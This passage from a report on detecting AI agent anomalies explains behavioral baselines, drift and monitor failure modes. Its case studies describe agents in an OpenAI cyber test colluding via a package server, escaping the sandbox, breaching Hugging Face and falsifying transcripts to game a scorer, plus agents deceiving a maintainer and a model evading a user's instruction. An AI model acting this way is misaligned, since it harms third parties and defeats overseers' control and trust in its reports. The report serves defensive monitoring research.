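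The method is also slow. On an H100, a high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma and 26 for Llama with 1,000 altered versions of each model, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Checking every step of a 100-step run on the Llama model would take about 43 minutes. Those timings are for processing hundreds of examples together, so an operator who judged each step as it happened would also have to store the altered models or recreate them. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and using their method only on suspicious cases. Even that requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model through an online service doesn't have.

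### Unfamiliar inputs

Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary. Part of it concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the model's training data. For this test, they changed the score to track all of the model's predicted probabilities instead of the loss on one answer. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the better of their two versions had an AUROC of 0.865 for unfamiliar images fairly similar to the training data, compared with 0.906 for the best existing method. For very different images, batch scoring reached 0.939, slightly above the best existing method's 0.930.

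### Whether influence follows mechanism or wording

Functional attribution can help with an unstable agent only if correlated losses reflect a shared mechanism more than shared wording. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) provides the best evidence for this. It ranks 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers from two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents tended to have a similar influence on answers to math questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Formatting explained some of this pattern, but the pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning.

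The detector uses a covariance method from Kreer and colleagues, who found that it linked words with the same meaning, such as "She" and the French "elle". *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) used the same kind of correlation to separate addition from division in a small network. But the two operations used different input symbols, so the separation could partly reflect the symbols. The most highly correlated photographs often shared a color, texture or layout.

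Other work has found that influence depends on wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that a training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. *Concept Influence* (2026) argues that standard influence functions rely too heavily on the prompt's syntax.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical feature or fact, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. For constructions such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the feature, compared with at most 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. Still, sentences with the relevant property usually had more influence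 on average than the others. This average matters more for the detector, which combines many trusted examples instead of relying on the top few. But Sindlinger and colleagues used other approximations of influence, so their figures may not carry over to the covariance method.

### Inferences for unstable agents

None of these experiments tested an agent, so the following is inference. The method's main potential advantage is that surface variation may not affect its score. If the airline's agent rewords its notes and emails but still applies the fare rules as usual, the losses on the new run should rise and fall with those on trusted refunds, and the score should stay high. However, the method's sensitivity to word order suggests that rewording would still affect the score somewhat.

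Rare legitimate tasks could cause false alarms. Suppose 95% of the trusted runs are seat changes and 5% are refunds, and that losses have a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task and 0.1 between runs of different tasks. The average correlation with the trusted runs is about 0.58 for a new seat change but only 0.13 for a new refund. Grouping the trusted runs by task and using the highest group average would give both a score of 0.6. A task with no trusted runs, such as the airline's first claim for a damaged wheelchair, would still score 0.1 and look as unusual as a backdoor.

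Functional attribution could also miss some harmful actions. An agent may pay a refund to a stranger using the same planning and tool-calling mechanisms as for any other refund. In that case, nothing has to lie in flat directions, so the argument for detection no longer applies, and trusted refunds may explain the output well. In the language tests, the loss was also an average over the whole response, so if the stranger's account number made up 8 of 200 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), it would contribute only 4% of the weight.

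Researchers could test these inferences with four groups of runs from one agent whose parameters they can alter. The table lists the result expected if each inference is correct.

| Group of runs | Predicted correlation with trusted runs | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar refunds, repeated and reworded | High | No |
| Legitimate tasks with no trusted runs | Low | No |
| A planted trigger makes the agent pay a stranger | Low | Yes |
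| A message that the agent reads persuades it to pay a stranger | High | Yes |

The refund runs should have similar lengths and use the same tools, so that the detector cannot pick out the dangerous ones by either feature. The researchers would set the threshold on separate trusted runs, keep the erratic runs in the test, and score the same runs with a Mahalanobis detector. If functional attribution flagged fewer of the reworded refunds than the Mahalanobis detector did, at the same recall for the planted trigger, it would have accounted for some of the instability. If it also flagged the unfamiliar tasks as often as the planted trigger, the operator could not tell from an alarm whether a run was dangerous or merely new. Low recall on the last group would mean that the detector misses harm done by ordinary means.

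## Baselines for deployed agents that keep changing

A company that rents its model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations, so its baseline has to come from what the agent does. That behavior can change whenever someone edits the prompt, adds a tool or replaces the model, and the provider may change the model without telling anyone. A baseline that adapts too slowly causes alarms for weeks after harmless updates, while one that adapts too quickly treats a dangerous change as normal before anyone has looked at it.

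### What Amazon recommends

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, part of its detailed advice for companies that run agents, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent. The data should cover how many rounds of reasoning the agent goes through, how often it selects each tool, how often it escalates a case, how many tasks it completes, and how its confidence scores are distributed.

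AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* adds that the right measures depend on the agent. An operator might count commits and commands for a coding agent, or outgoing emails and retrievals of data across customers for a customer-support agent. The airline would learn more about danger by counting these emails and retrievals than by counting reasoning rounds, because a leak of passport data would probably involve an outgoing email, a retrieval across customers, or both.

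AWS gives numerical thresholds mainly for costs. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at 2σ and a critical alert at 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the baseline data. It also suggests starting thresholds for specific faults, such as an alert when a reasoning loop uses five times the average number of tokens per session. If measurements follow a bell curve, about 4.6% of normal measurements lie more than 2σ from the mean and 0.27% lie more than 3σ away. An airline that checked four cost measures every hour would get about four warnings a day from a healthy agent, and a critical alert about every four days.

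Two weeks is also a short time for estimating σ. With 14 daily totals, the estimate is typically off by about 20%. If it is 20% too low, the 3σ alert is actually set at 2.4σ and flags 1.6% of normal days, six times the intended share. Hourly data would give more readings, but they would still cover each day of the week only twice.

AWS distinguishes three types of drift so that operators don't apply the wrong remedy. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when a storm causes a surge in refund requests. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs, as when new fare rules make the same request eligible for a refund. Performance drift is a decline in the quality of the agent's output. These categories don't show whether a change is dangerous. An agent that starts adding passport numbers to its emails might still handle refunds as well as before.

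Under the guidance, performance anomalies go to automated investigation, behavioral anomalies go to human reviewers, and security-relevant anomalies go straight to escalation. But someone has to classify the anomaly first, and a sudden rise in outgoing emails could be a normal response to a storm or a sign of a data leak.

All of this is guidance, not evidence of detection performance. AWS reports no recall or false-positive rate for detectors built this way.

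### Daily averages and single runs

Most of the measures AWS recommends are totals or averages over many runs, which smooth out run-to-run variation. Suppose the airline's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, and its anomaly scores have a standard deviation of 1 across runs. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the daily average is about 0.03. An erratic agent can therefore have a steady daily average, and a shift of 0.1 in that average would stand out.

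A single dangerous run would not stand out in the daily average, because a run that scores 6 raises it by only 0.006, about a fifth of the average's standard deviation. Daily averages are suited to detecting changes that affect many runs, such as a faulty update, but the airline would need to check each run separately to catch one payment to a stranger.

### Whether agents are more regular than people

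Security teams have long used similar baselines to find stolen accounts and dishonest employees. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* explains that this works because most people keep predictable hours, use the same applications and connect from familiar places. It argues that companies have mature tools of this kind for people but comparatively few for agents.

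Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, argues that agents lack such stable habits. The same agent makes different low-level system calls from run to run, and its models, prompts and tools change weekly or daily. Agents may also lack a lasting identity, because many run on Kubernetes, which hosts software in temporary units called pods that may last from minutes to a few hours. A detector that learns each pod separately spends most of its time learning. Hirschberg proposes attaching the baseline to the deployment, the long-lived entity the pods belong to, so that every new pod inherits it. He co-founded ARMO, which sells a product that works this way, and he gives no measurements of how well it detects attacks.

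Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, who work in security at Salesforce, took the opposite view at a conference in March 2026. They monitor Agentforce, where Salesforce's customers build their own agents. According to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a summary of their talk, baselines for individual agents produced substantially fewer false positives than baselines for users alone, because an agent's logic is more constrained and predictable than human behavior. Their detector measures how often a session queries the database, how much of the data it reads and how rarely agents access the fields it reads. It compares these measures with the history of the user, the agent and the customer organization.

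The platform handles about 1.8 million prompts and more than 12,000 active agents a day, and the detector raises fewer than 30 alerts a day. The low alert count doesn't show that the agents behave regularly, because a strict enough threshold would produce equally few alerts for erratic agents, and the speakers recommend tuning a detector to produce the desired number of alerts. The summary doesn't include recall, and the team was still working out which past alerts had been correct.

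The two sides are partly describing different behavior. The airline's agent may take its steps in a different order every time but still read only bookings and fare rules, so its data access would give a steady baseline even though its system calls would not. The agent may also behave consistently between updates and change abruptly at each one. The breadth of its job also matters, because a refund agent has fewer options than the coding agents Mehta tested, some of which varied widely from run to run. A company could settle the dispute by comparing how much the same kinds of data access vary for one agent and for one employee over the same months. Neither source reports such a comparison.

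The choice of measure can also create irregularity. Rittinghouse and Huang built a score for the complexity of database queries, expecting data thieves to write complicated ones. They abandoned it because the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected each agent's design.

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security and intelligence about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Timing is one of the most useful habits to track in people, but the researchers rate nonstop activity at an inhuman pace as a weak signal of such systems because it is easy to mimic. The experts had more confidence in signals from an agent's output, especially when the agent did far more than its task required or applied great sophistication to a trivial goal.

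In one example from the study, a coding agent at AWS that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An agent can also do more than its task requires without being dangerous, for example by reading the fare rules seven times. The interviews provide expert opinion, and Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents because no such incidents have been confirmed.

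### Unannounced changes in hosted models

Even an agent with a narrow job can change overnight if its provider changes the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which 10 providers serve their models. For more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

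These log-probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other requests share the same server. The researchers therefore compared the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the previous 24. They counted a change only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved the 19 OpenAI endpoints. If changes come at random at the overall rate, an endpoint has a 6% chance of changing while an operator collects four weeks of baseline data and a 58% chance of changing within a year. For the provider Fireworks, which had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, the four-week chance is about 15%.

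The researchers couldn't confirm the changes. Two providers declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Two others didn't reply. One suspected change was probably a superficial difference in how the endpoint turned tokens into text. The true number could also be higher, because the rule ignores small shifts and a gradual change would hardly show in a day-to-day comparison.

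Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid the need for them by looking for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. If the model's raw scores for the tokens differ by g and the temperature is T, the chance of the higher-scoring token, ignoring all others, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

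An exact tie gives 50%. If a small update moves the scores apart by 0.05, P rises only to 51% at a temperature of 1 but to 99% at 0.01, so a few repeated requests at the lower temperature reveal the change. The researchers find prompts with near-ties by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different answers. The prompts on which a model is least stable are therefore the best for detecting an update. The same sensitivity could affect agents. If an agent's choice between two tools is nearly tied, a trivial update might switch it.

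The 2026 paper also cites confirmed incidents. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A baseline refitted every week would have included the degraded responses long before the repair. In the same year, Grok on the social network X ran on altered standing instructions three times, because of rogue employees or a faulty update.

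None of these works measures how many false alarms an update causes in an agent's detector. The nearest evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Changing the temperature hardly affected the ranking in SILENT-Bench, while new tasks raised the false-alarm rate to nearly twice the intended level in Gao's test.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulates a company with 200 people and 23 software services but no AI agents. Behavioral baselines caught 56% of attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day, which gives an idea of how much ordinary new behavior they flag. Within a limit of ten false alarms a day, they caught only 7%. Combining signals about the same person or system, with more weight on rare ones, raised this to 49%. The detection methods' ranking held up under drift, such as product launches and reorganizations, but this doesn't show how many extra alarms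 the drift caused.

### How fast the baseline should follow

An operator can keep the original baseline, refit it at intervals or update it continuously. A common rule for continuous updating moves the baseline a fixed fraction λ of the way toward each new measurement:

b_t = b_(t−1) + λ(x_t − b_(t−1))

Here x_t is the measurement on day t and b_t is the baseline after that day's update. Both are in standard deviations and start at 0. The detector compares each new measurement with the previous day's baseline and raises an alert if the gap reaches 3.

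Suppose λ is 0.1 and the agent's behavior drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a day. Each day, the drift adds 0.05 to the gap and the update removes a tenth of it, so the gap levels off at 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. After 100 days, the behavior has moved by 5 standard deviations, but the measured gap is still about 0.5 and the detector has raised no alert. Any drift slower than 0.3 standard deviations a day would also go undetected, even though it could add up to almost 30 standard deviations in 100 days.

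Real measurements also vary from day to day. If this variation has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an upward alert on a given day is about 0.7% with the drift and 0.2% without it. An operator would probably mistake the occasional extra alert for an ordinary false alarm.

The table leaves out daily variation and compares this slow drift with a harmless update that permanently shifts the measurement by 4. The periodic baseline is the average of the previous 28 days, and the update arrives just after a refit.

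| Baseline | Slow drift over 100 days | Sudden shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Alerts from day 60 | Alerts every day |
| Refitted every 28 days | Gap stays below about 2.1, no alert | Alerts for 28 days |
| Updated daily, λ = 0.1 | Gap settles at 0.5, no alert | Alerts for 3 days |

Only the fixed baseline catches the slow drift, but it never stops flagging the harmless update. The continuous baseline stops flagging the update after three days, but it would do so even if the update were dangerous and nobody had investigated the alerts.

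A smaller λ doesn't remove this conflict. With λ at 0.01, the detector catches the slow drift after about three months, but it also flags the harmless update for about four weeks. Leaving flagged days out of the baseline would stop it from absorbing sudden shifts but wouldn't help with slow drift, because the detector never flags those days.

AWS favors adaptive baselines, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day, and says adaptive baselines can catch gradual shifts that static thresholds miss. They catch those shifts only if the behavior changes faster than the baseline. If the airline refitted its baseline every week to the previous seven days, the gap in the example would never exceed 0.5. AWS adds a separate monitor on the bill to catch gradual cost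 increases that don't show up in the operational data.

### Keeping slow changes visible

An operator can combine an adaptive baseline with a fixed one. The adaptive baseline catches sudden changes, and the fixed baseline measures how far the agent's behavior has moved since a person last approved it. In the example, the fixed baseline raises its first alert on day 60. If reviewers find the change harmless and reset the fixed baseline, continued drift at the same rate triggers one review every 60 days. Harmless updates also trigger reviews, but each causes alerts only until someone approves it.

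A separate baseline for each version of the agent avoids comparing new behavior with old, but each baseline starts without data. Rittinghouse and Huang expect a new agent to trigger extra false alarms for about its first 14 days. If each new version takes as long to settle, a team that releases one every week will always have extra false alarms.

Tests before release can supply some of the missing data. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends scheduled canary evaluations, regular tests meant to reveal changes in behavior after model updates. If the airline ran the same 100 refund tasks every night, a change in the results couldn't be due to differences between customers. Regular runs would also help detect unannounced changes, which leave the version label unchanged. However, the tests wouldn't cover other tasks, and simulated customers don't behave quite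 like real ones.

Change records help explain an alert. Hirschberg recommends asking whether a change in behavior matches a recorded update, whether the agent's other habits are intact, and whether its use of computing resources is within the usual range. In one of his examples, a data-analysis agent starts using a new set of permissions two hours after a prompt revision. The timing is consistent with the revision, but a new prompt doesn't normally require new permissions, so he would investigate.

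Timing alone is weak evidence when a team changes its agent often. If the airline modifies its agent on five days out of seven, a dangerous change that begins on a random day has a 71% chance of coinciding with a recorded update. The update itself may also cause the danger, as Hirschberg acknowledges.

Human review before each refit can keep harmful runs out of the trusted set, but a random sample has to be large to catch rare ones. If 1% of runs are harmful, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 299. Reviewing the most unusual runs first would help only if the harmful ones had high anomaly scores. Reviewers may also become less careful. Bollinger and colleagues report that operators check an agent's output less critically as it proves useful, and that they gradually hand over decisions without intending to. AWS recommends that more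 than one person approve returning an agent to service after a detector has shut it down, and an operator could apply the same rule to refitting a baseline.

### Requiring repeated flags

False alarms do more harm when an alert stops the agent. For serious anomalies, AWS recommends automatically saving the agent's state, then revoking its credentials and notifying the systems that depend on it. If the alarm is false, the airline's customers lose their service unnecessarily. Salesforce plans to allow automatic shutdowns only after its detector passes tests against simulated attacks.

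An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring several flags before acting. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in ten steps is 9.6%. The chance of three or more is about 0.01%.

In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tested rules of this kind on an image classifier whose stored parameters had been corrupted. When the damage affected accuracy, their detector flagged at least 66.5% of images. An alarm after two flags in three images would detect the weakest of these faults within 12 images at least 99% of the time, and each group of three would have a 0.03% chance of a false alarm. Requiring four flags in six would cause about one false alarm in 9.2 million images and still detect the weakest fault within 12 images 94% of the time. These figures assume that flags are independent, and the researchers recommend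 checking the rules on real sequences of normal images.

However, an agent's false flags tend to cluster. Suppose the false-positive rate is still 1% overall, but half of all false flags are followed by another on the next step. The chance of three or more false flags in ten steps is then about 1.2%, roughly 100 times what it would be if the steps were independent. Rules based on repeated flags therefore work worst on agents whose unusual behavior lasts for a while, even if that behavior is harmless.

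The rules also catch persistent problems more readily than brief ones. The detector can flag a corrupted classifier on any image, but a single dangerous step can produce only one flag, so it can't trigger a rule that requires three. Even a harmful plan with three steps could go undetected. If the detector flags each step 75% of the time, independently, it catches the plan in 98% of cases when one flag is enough and in 42% when three are required. But an agent that reads the fare rules seven times in a row could easily produce three flags.

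The airline could instead require repeated flags only for steps it can undo, and judge every payment on its own before the money leaves. With a 1% false-positive rate on payments, it would hold about 10 of 1,000 normal refunds a day for review. If a flag on any of the four steps in a refund were enough to hold it, the airline would hold about 39.

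## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack: unauthorized behavior shared by most agents

Building a baseline from recent runs means assuming that most of those runs are harmless. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, several hundred agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found a way to communicate, and most of those that used it joined the attack, so attacking was normal behavior within that group.

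OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day METR, which evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text.

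### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed only the intended vulnerability and said that any other approach would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without direct internet access. It had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do.

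Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could send messages through a shared server for software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between July 8 and July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

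The agents reached the internet without permission, found login credentials that people had accidentally made public, and used them against Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counts about 700 agents in the attack.

METR concludes that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scorer worked. They already knew how to compute the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

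### What OpenAI noticed

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and some agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. The table lists the later alerts OpenAI reports.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert after heavy agent traffic had crashed the package server, which agents had taken over | Rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
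| July 19 | An alert about unusual requests involving access permissions | Stopped ExploitGym and, on July 20, found the link to Hugging Face |

The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

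The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so monitoring picked up unusual activity in time. OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the run continue. One plausible reason is that scanning a network looks like ordinary behavior in a cybersecurity test.

### Comparing agents with their peers

The reports contain no anomaly scores, so the following analysis of possible baselines is inference.

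In a large test, the behavior of all the other agents is a natural baseline for any one agent. Whether the attackers would stand out depends on which other agents the detector compares them with. The first row of the table assumes that "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

| Comparison group | Agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% |
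| Users of the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

A detector that flags the most unusual 1% of a group would flag 12 of the 1,200 board users, so it could catch at most 1.7% of the 700 attackers. Among 20,000 agents, it would flag 200 and could catch up to 29% of the attackers. In the group of 533, the few agents that stayed out of the attack would be the unusual ones, so the detector might flag them instead of the attackers.

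Comparing each agent with the widest group gives the best chance of detection, but a careful operator might compare it only with agents that had the same task and reasoning budget, because this normally removes harmless variation. Agents with harder tasks and more time to reason were more likely to join the board, so under this narrower comparison the detector would more often compare attackers with other attackers.

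Peer comparison also works poorly when agents influence each other. METR found that participation among board users rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Repeating a task many times would normally reveal an erratic agent because it would behave differently from the others, but these agents were no longer acting independently.

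A change across the whole group may be easier to detect than one unusual agent. If OpenAI had tracked the hourly share of agents contacting Hugging Face, the jump on July 11 would probably have stood out. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00 UTC, and the agents first ran their own code on a Hugging Face server at 16:07. An hourly check could have left about ten hours to intervene, although the agents had already obtained some of the company's internal credentials by 06:00.

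Earlier runs would have been a safer comparison only if agents had not behaved the same way in them, but agents had been leaving messages for each other in training since May. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run for the main model, it found that the rate of unauthorized communication had stayed roughly constant while more serious kinds, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. A baseline that only counted unauthorized messages would have shown almost no change, and the messages would have counted as normal, as any consistent fault in a trusted set would.

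The attack also differs from the erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues expect from long tasks. At OpenAI, agents that could work longer were more likely to join a common effort. Hägele and colleagues studied independent runs, so the findings don't conflict, but variation between isolated runs is a poor guide to what agents will do once they can communicate.

### Comparing the attack with ordinary cybersecurity tests

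An operator could instead compare the agents with agents in earlier cybersecurity tests, but these tests require attacks. An agent doing its job correctly writes code to exploit a program and takes data the program was supposed to protect. A detector that records only the type of action would record much the same actions when an agent attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI says its customer safeguards would have flagged the agents' responses in ExploitGym as unsafe. But those safeguards are designed to block the kind of work the agents were assigned, so they would have flagged every agent without showing which ones had left the test.

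In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A baseline fitted to customer use would therefore be of little use for the same model in a research test, and one fitted to the research test would set the alert threshold far too high for customer use.

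The dangerous actions are the ones aimed at targets the agent had no permission to act on. The table compares rarity with a simple rule that lists permitted targets. The entries on rarity are inferences from findings in the two reports, such as OpenAI's finding that its agents rarely gave up on a task.

| Behavior | Rare among board users | On a permitted target | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the assigned program | No | Yes | No |
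| Gives up on an impossible task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks Hugging Face | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves messages on the package server | No | Yes | Not by itself |

A detector based on rarity would flag the agent that gives up and miss the attack. The rule classifies both correctly, and it would flag the first agent to contact Hugging Face as readily as the seven-hundredth. Like the check that compares a refund's destination with the account on the booking, it doesn't depend on how often agents make the mistake.

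### What a list of permitted targets cannot anticipate

The rule fails in the last row of the table because the package server was a permitted target and the agents had valid credentials for it. OpenAI notes that they did not need to exploit a vulnerability to build the first message board. Nobody had anticipated that a software server could carry messages, so every message would have passed a check against a list of permitted targets. A narrower rule could have limited what agents were allowed to write there, but only if someone had foreseen this use.

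Rules can also miss indirect connections. OpenAI had a rule against direct internet access, and on July 9 its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The agent then found a route through the package server. A rule has to cover a request's final destination, because a check on the first connection would show only an approved internal service. OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections to approved destinations at several independent layers. It also added alerts for attempts to get around these restrictions, since even a blocked attempt is useful evidence.

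Strict limits can also provoke the behavior they are supposed to prevent. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files its network restrictions blocked. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break into the package server. OpenAI had not intended to make the task impossible. An operator who tightens a list of targets therefore needs to check that agents can still do their work, or the rule will generate more probing and alarms.

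Both kinds of detector also depend on accurate records. Many agents wanted to alter their transcripts to mislead a scorer they imagined. METR found false entries for tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These entries were obvious, small-scale tests, but METR can't rule out subtler changes. A detector that reads tool calls from such a transcript would score actions that never took place. Network records kept outside the agents' reach would be harder to falsify.

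### Ten of 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

Unauthorized actions were less common in a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

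| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

A detector could look for rare actions, since more than nine in ten runs contained no such action. If it caught all ten runs that did and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 112, nearly half of its alarms would be correct. Detection would be harder for an operator who compared Mythos 5's runs only with each other, because a fifth of them contained such an action.

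AISI discovered the incident through unusual activity. On July 28, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But the behavior had begun on July 25, and the alert initially led staff to only one of the runs involved. AISI found the others by searching the transcripts.

This doesn't show that an anomaly detector would have separated the ten runs from harmless oddities. AISI doesn't report how unusual the other 112 runs were. Some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, which could easily cause strange but harmless behavior. The ten runs are also connected, since most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Even if the runs were independent and a detector caught all ten, its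 true recall could plausibly be as low as 69%.

Checking individual steps would be even harder. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports 212,840 messages in the 122 runs. If each unsanctioned action took ten messages, there would be 190 messages to detect. A detector that caught all of them with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 2,100 harmless messages, so only 8% of its alarms would be correct.

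A list of permitted targets would have helped little in this test, because AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. A useful rule would have needed to distinguish downloading a file from creating an account or proposing a change to someone else's code. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

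### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Permission can also depend on what an agent is trying to achieve over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the user told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. Posting there is ordinary behavior for a coding agent and was unauthorized only because of the user's instruction.

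OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit, and can pause the session for the user to review before it continues. Because the monitor tests for breaches of permission rather than distance from normal runs, harmless variation in how the agent works should affect its results less.

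To evaluate the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no counts, alert rate or false-positive rate. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out, so the low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

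Run-to-run variation also complicates the evaluation. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehavior in a replay, so a fall in incidents could be due to chance. Replaying each situation many times, with and without the monitor, would separate the monitor's effect from chance. OpenAI has also kept adjusting the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were common enough to bother users.

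According to IT Brief UK, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months while covering tens of millions of trajectories, or at most about one alert per 20,000 trajectories. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but this doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out misbehavior that nobody noticed.

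Before the attack, OpenAI had focused such monitoring on internal coding rather than on research tests like ExploitGym. It now says its current system, which also reads the reasoning models write before they act, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI also tested a separate model that checks sensitive actions before they run. Using records from the incident, it found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

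Neither claim includes a false-positive rate on harmless runs, which matters at this scale. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In a test with 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly raised such an alert for 0.1% of them would produce 20 false alerts.
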